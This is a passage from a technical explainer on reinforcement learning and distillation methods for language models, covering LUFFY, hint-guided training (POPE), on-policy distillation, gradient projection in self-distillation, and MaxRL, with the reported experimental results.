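Cloning followed by reinforcement learning did better than reinforcement learning alone in mathematics but scored more than 12 points lower in other subjects. LUFFY did well in both and used 59% of the computing time of the two-stage method. Outside mathematics, though, it led reinforcement learning alone by just half a point.

LUFFY helped most clearly when a weaker model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, was trained on a set of hard problems. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's reward fell to zero because it almost never produced a correct answer. With LUFFY, the model improved steadily.

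LUFFY needs complete solutions in roughly the form the model is supposed to write. A stronger model can provide these, but human solutions are usually much shorter and leave out the false starts and checks in a model's reasoning. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reported that training on demonstrations often limited later gains from reinforcement learning, and that mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning could make training unstable. It therefore used solutions only as hints.

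Their method works as follows:

1. Take the opening of a human or other trusted solution to a hard problem.
2. Add it to the question, with an instruction to build on it.
3. Let the model write the rest, and reward it if the final answer is correct.
4. Train on these guided questions together with the original questions, which have no hint.

The model is never trained to copy the hint. This method reverses the roles in DAgger by having the model choose actions in situations the expert reached.

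The 20-choice lock shows why practising with hints can help a model when it has none. Once the model has learned the last ten choices with a hint, it can open the lock without one whenever it guesses the first ten correctly. This happens about once in 1,000 tries, compared with once in a million if it had to guess all 20. The method works only if the model recognises that it has reached the same point where the hint had placed it. Qu and colleagues think language models often do, because they revisit and reconsider earlier steps as they reason.

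They tested the method on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost never solved, even in 128 attempts. Several ways of encouraging exploration had failed here. A bonus for spreading probability over more words made the model's output increasingly random without helping it solve more problems. Adding easier problems sped up progress at first, but the model then levelled off below the level it reached when trained on the hard problems alone, because training kept improving the answers that already earned rewards.

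With hints, the model solved 10% more of the hard training problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On recent mathematics competitions, its best results were 58% with one attempt and 83% with 16, compared with 48% and 77% for the starting model. The competition gains reflect both the hints and reinforcement learning in general.

Cai and colleagues had handled such problems by cloning a few teacher solutions before each round of GRPO. Hints avoid the cloning, but the model must follow instructions well enough to continue a solution it couldn't have started. Someone must also know how the solution starts, so hints don't help with problems that nobody has begun to solve.

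### Having a teacher score each word

In all the methods so far, a rating arrives only after the model finishes an answer. *On-policy distillation* gives a separate signal for every word. Agarwal and colleagues studied it in 2024, and Thinking Machines promoted it in 2025. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates the probability it would have given to each word the student chose. The weight on each word is

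log q(word) − log p(word)

where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's.

Suppose the student is about to write how long a pineapple spends in storage, and gives "months" a probability of 0.9 and "weeks" 0.1. The teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. "Months" gets a weight of −4.5 if the student writes it, and "weeks" gets +2.3. If both models give "roughly" a probability of 0.5, its weight is 0. The teacher's scores therefore show which word is decisive without extra sampling, which a single rating for the whole answer can't do.

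The method uses a policy gradient to train a student to imitate a teacher. The average weight over the student's answers is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so it is highest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher. Because the student writes the answers, it also learns from the teacher how to continue after its own mistakes.

Having the teacher score the words the student writes doesn't completely remove the exploration problem. If the student gives "weeks" a probability of only 0.001, it writes "months" almost every time, and the average push on the student's score for "weeks" is about 0.011. A rating of 1 for "weeks" and 0 for "months" would give a push of 0.001, and cloning the teacher's own answers would give 0.99. The comparison is much more favourable over a long answer, because the student needs to produce each word occasionally, not the whole correct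 sequence at once. The teacher can also score every possible next word instead of only the one the student wrote, which restores the full push but takes more computation.

A student that can't do what the teacher does still has a poor target. The block-stacking robot, for example, would learn to drop the pile, because the person sometimes drops it but never stacks slowly. The teacher's scores may also be unreliable on answers the teacher would never write, and a human overseer can't give a probability for every word.

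Developers without a stronger model can use a copy of the student as the teacher and give that copy extra information. Yu and colleagues studied agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation or shop on a simulated website. The teacher was the same model as the student, with written advice about the task added to its instructions. The student had to learn to act as if it had the advice, without ever seeing it.

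They combined this teacher with GRPO in three existing training methods, each of which ordinarily adds the two gradients. They compared adding the gradients with a projection that protects the reward gradient whenever the teacher's gradient opposes it. The table shows success rates for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training method | Household, simple sum | Household, projection | Shopping, simple sum | Shopping, projection |
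|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-SD | 76.4% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 59.4% |
| GRPO + OPSD | 65.0% | 80.9% | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| SDAR | 73.8% | 77.7% | 60.7% | 64.6% |

The projection helped in five of the six comparisons, but each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers evaluated each finished model four times, which measures the random variation in its answers but not how much results would vary between training runs. Only the gain of 15.9 points is large enough to stand out clearly. The protection is weaker in practice than in the formula, because the optimiser rescales the combined gradient and adds momentum from earlier updates.

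### Between expected reward and likelihood

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes MaxRL, a method that moves from the approval objective towards the log-likelihood that cloning maximises, without using demonstrations. It applies to tasks where each answer is either right or wrong.

The method starts from a way of writing the logarithm as a sum. If p is the chance of a correct answer to a question, then

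log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

Each power is the chance that a certain number of attempts all fail. Maximising the logarithm therefore means reducing the chance that one attempt fails, plus half the chance that two attempts both fail, plus a third of the chance that three all fail, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. MaxRL keeps the first T terms, which multiplies the approval gradient for each question by

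(1 − (1 − p)^T) / p

| Chance of a correct answer | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MaxRL, T = 16 | MaxRL, T = 1,024 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 15.9 | 641 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The program can estimate the gradient without calculating any of these terms. It samples N answers, adds up the log-probability gradients of the correct ones, and divides by the number of correct answers instead of by N. If none is correct, it leaves the model unchanged. The average of this estimate is exactly the gradient for T = N. More samples therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to log-likelihood as well as reducing the noise, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce the noise.

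With 16 answers and one success, ordinary REINFORCE divides that success's gradient by 16, while MaxRL gives it full weight. With eight successes, MaxRL's weights are only twice as large as REINFORCE's. As the number of sampled answers grows, the update approaches the average cloning gradient over the model's own correct answers, so the method in effect imitates a demonstrator who gives only those answers. The program also subtracts the average gradient of all 16 answers to reduce noise.

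In an image classification task where exact likelihood training was possible, MaxRL came close to matching it when given enough samples. Ordinary REINFORCE made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy, even with 1,024 samples per image. In a task with a million different mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than the leave-one-out method with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

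They also trained a small language model for 50 passes over a fixed set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and leave-one-out reached their highest accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them after about 30. The model trained with MaxRL also lost much less of its ability to find at least one correct answer in many attempts.

The experiments with larger models, of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, used about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 answers per problem. With many attempts per problem, the MaxRL-trained model solved more problems than both the starting model and the GRPO-trained model in seven of eight comparisons. With one attempt, its accuracy was similar to or better than that of the GRPO-trained model. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match the GRPO-trained model's success with repeated attempts, assuming a perfect checker picked out the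 correct answers.

Davis and Recht had seen no general reason to prefer one rescaling of the success probability over another, but these experiments give a practical reason to try a different one. However, if the checker mistakenly accepts a wrong answer and it is the only apparent success among 16, MaxRL gives it the same extra weight as a rare correct answer. In its current form, the method also can't use partial marks, such as an overseer's rating of 0.7.

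MaxRL still needs at least one success to learn from. Qu and colleagues tested related objectives, which reward at least one success in k attempts, on their hard problems. Models trained with these objectives solved fewer problems than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and larger k made the results worse.
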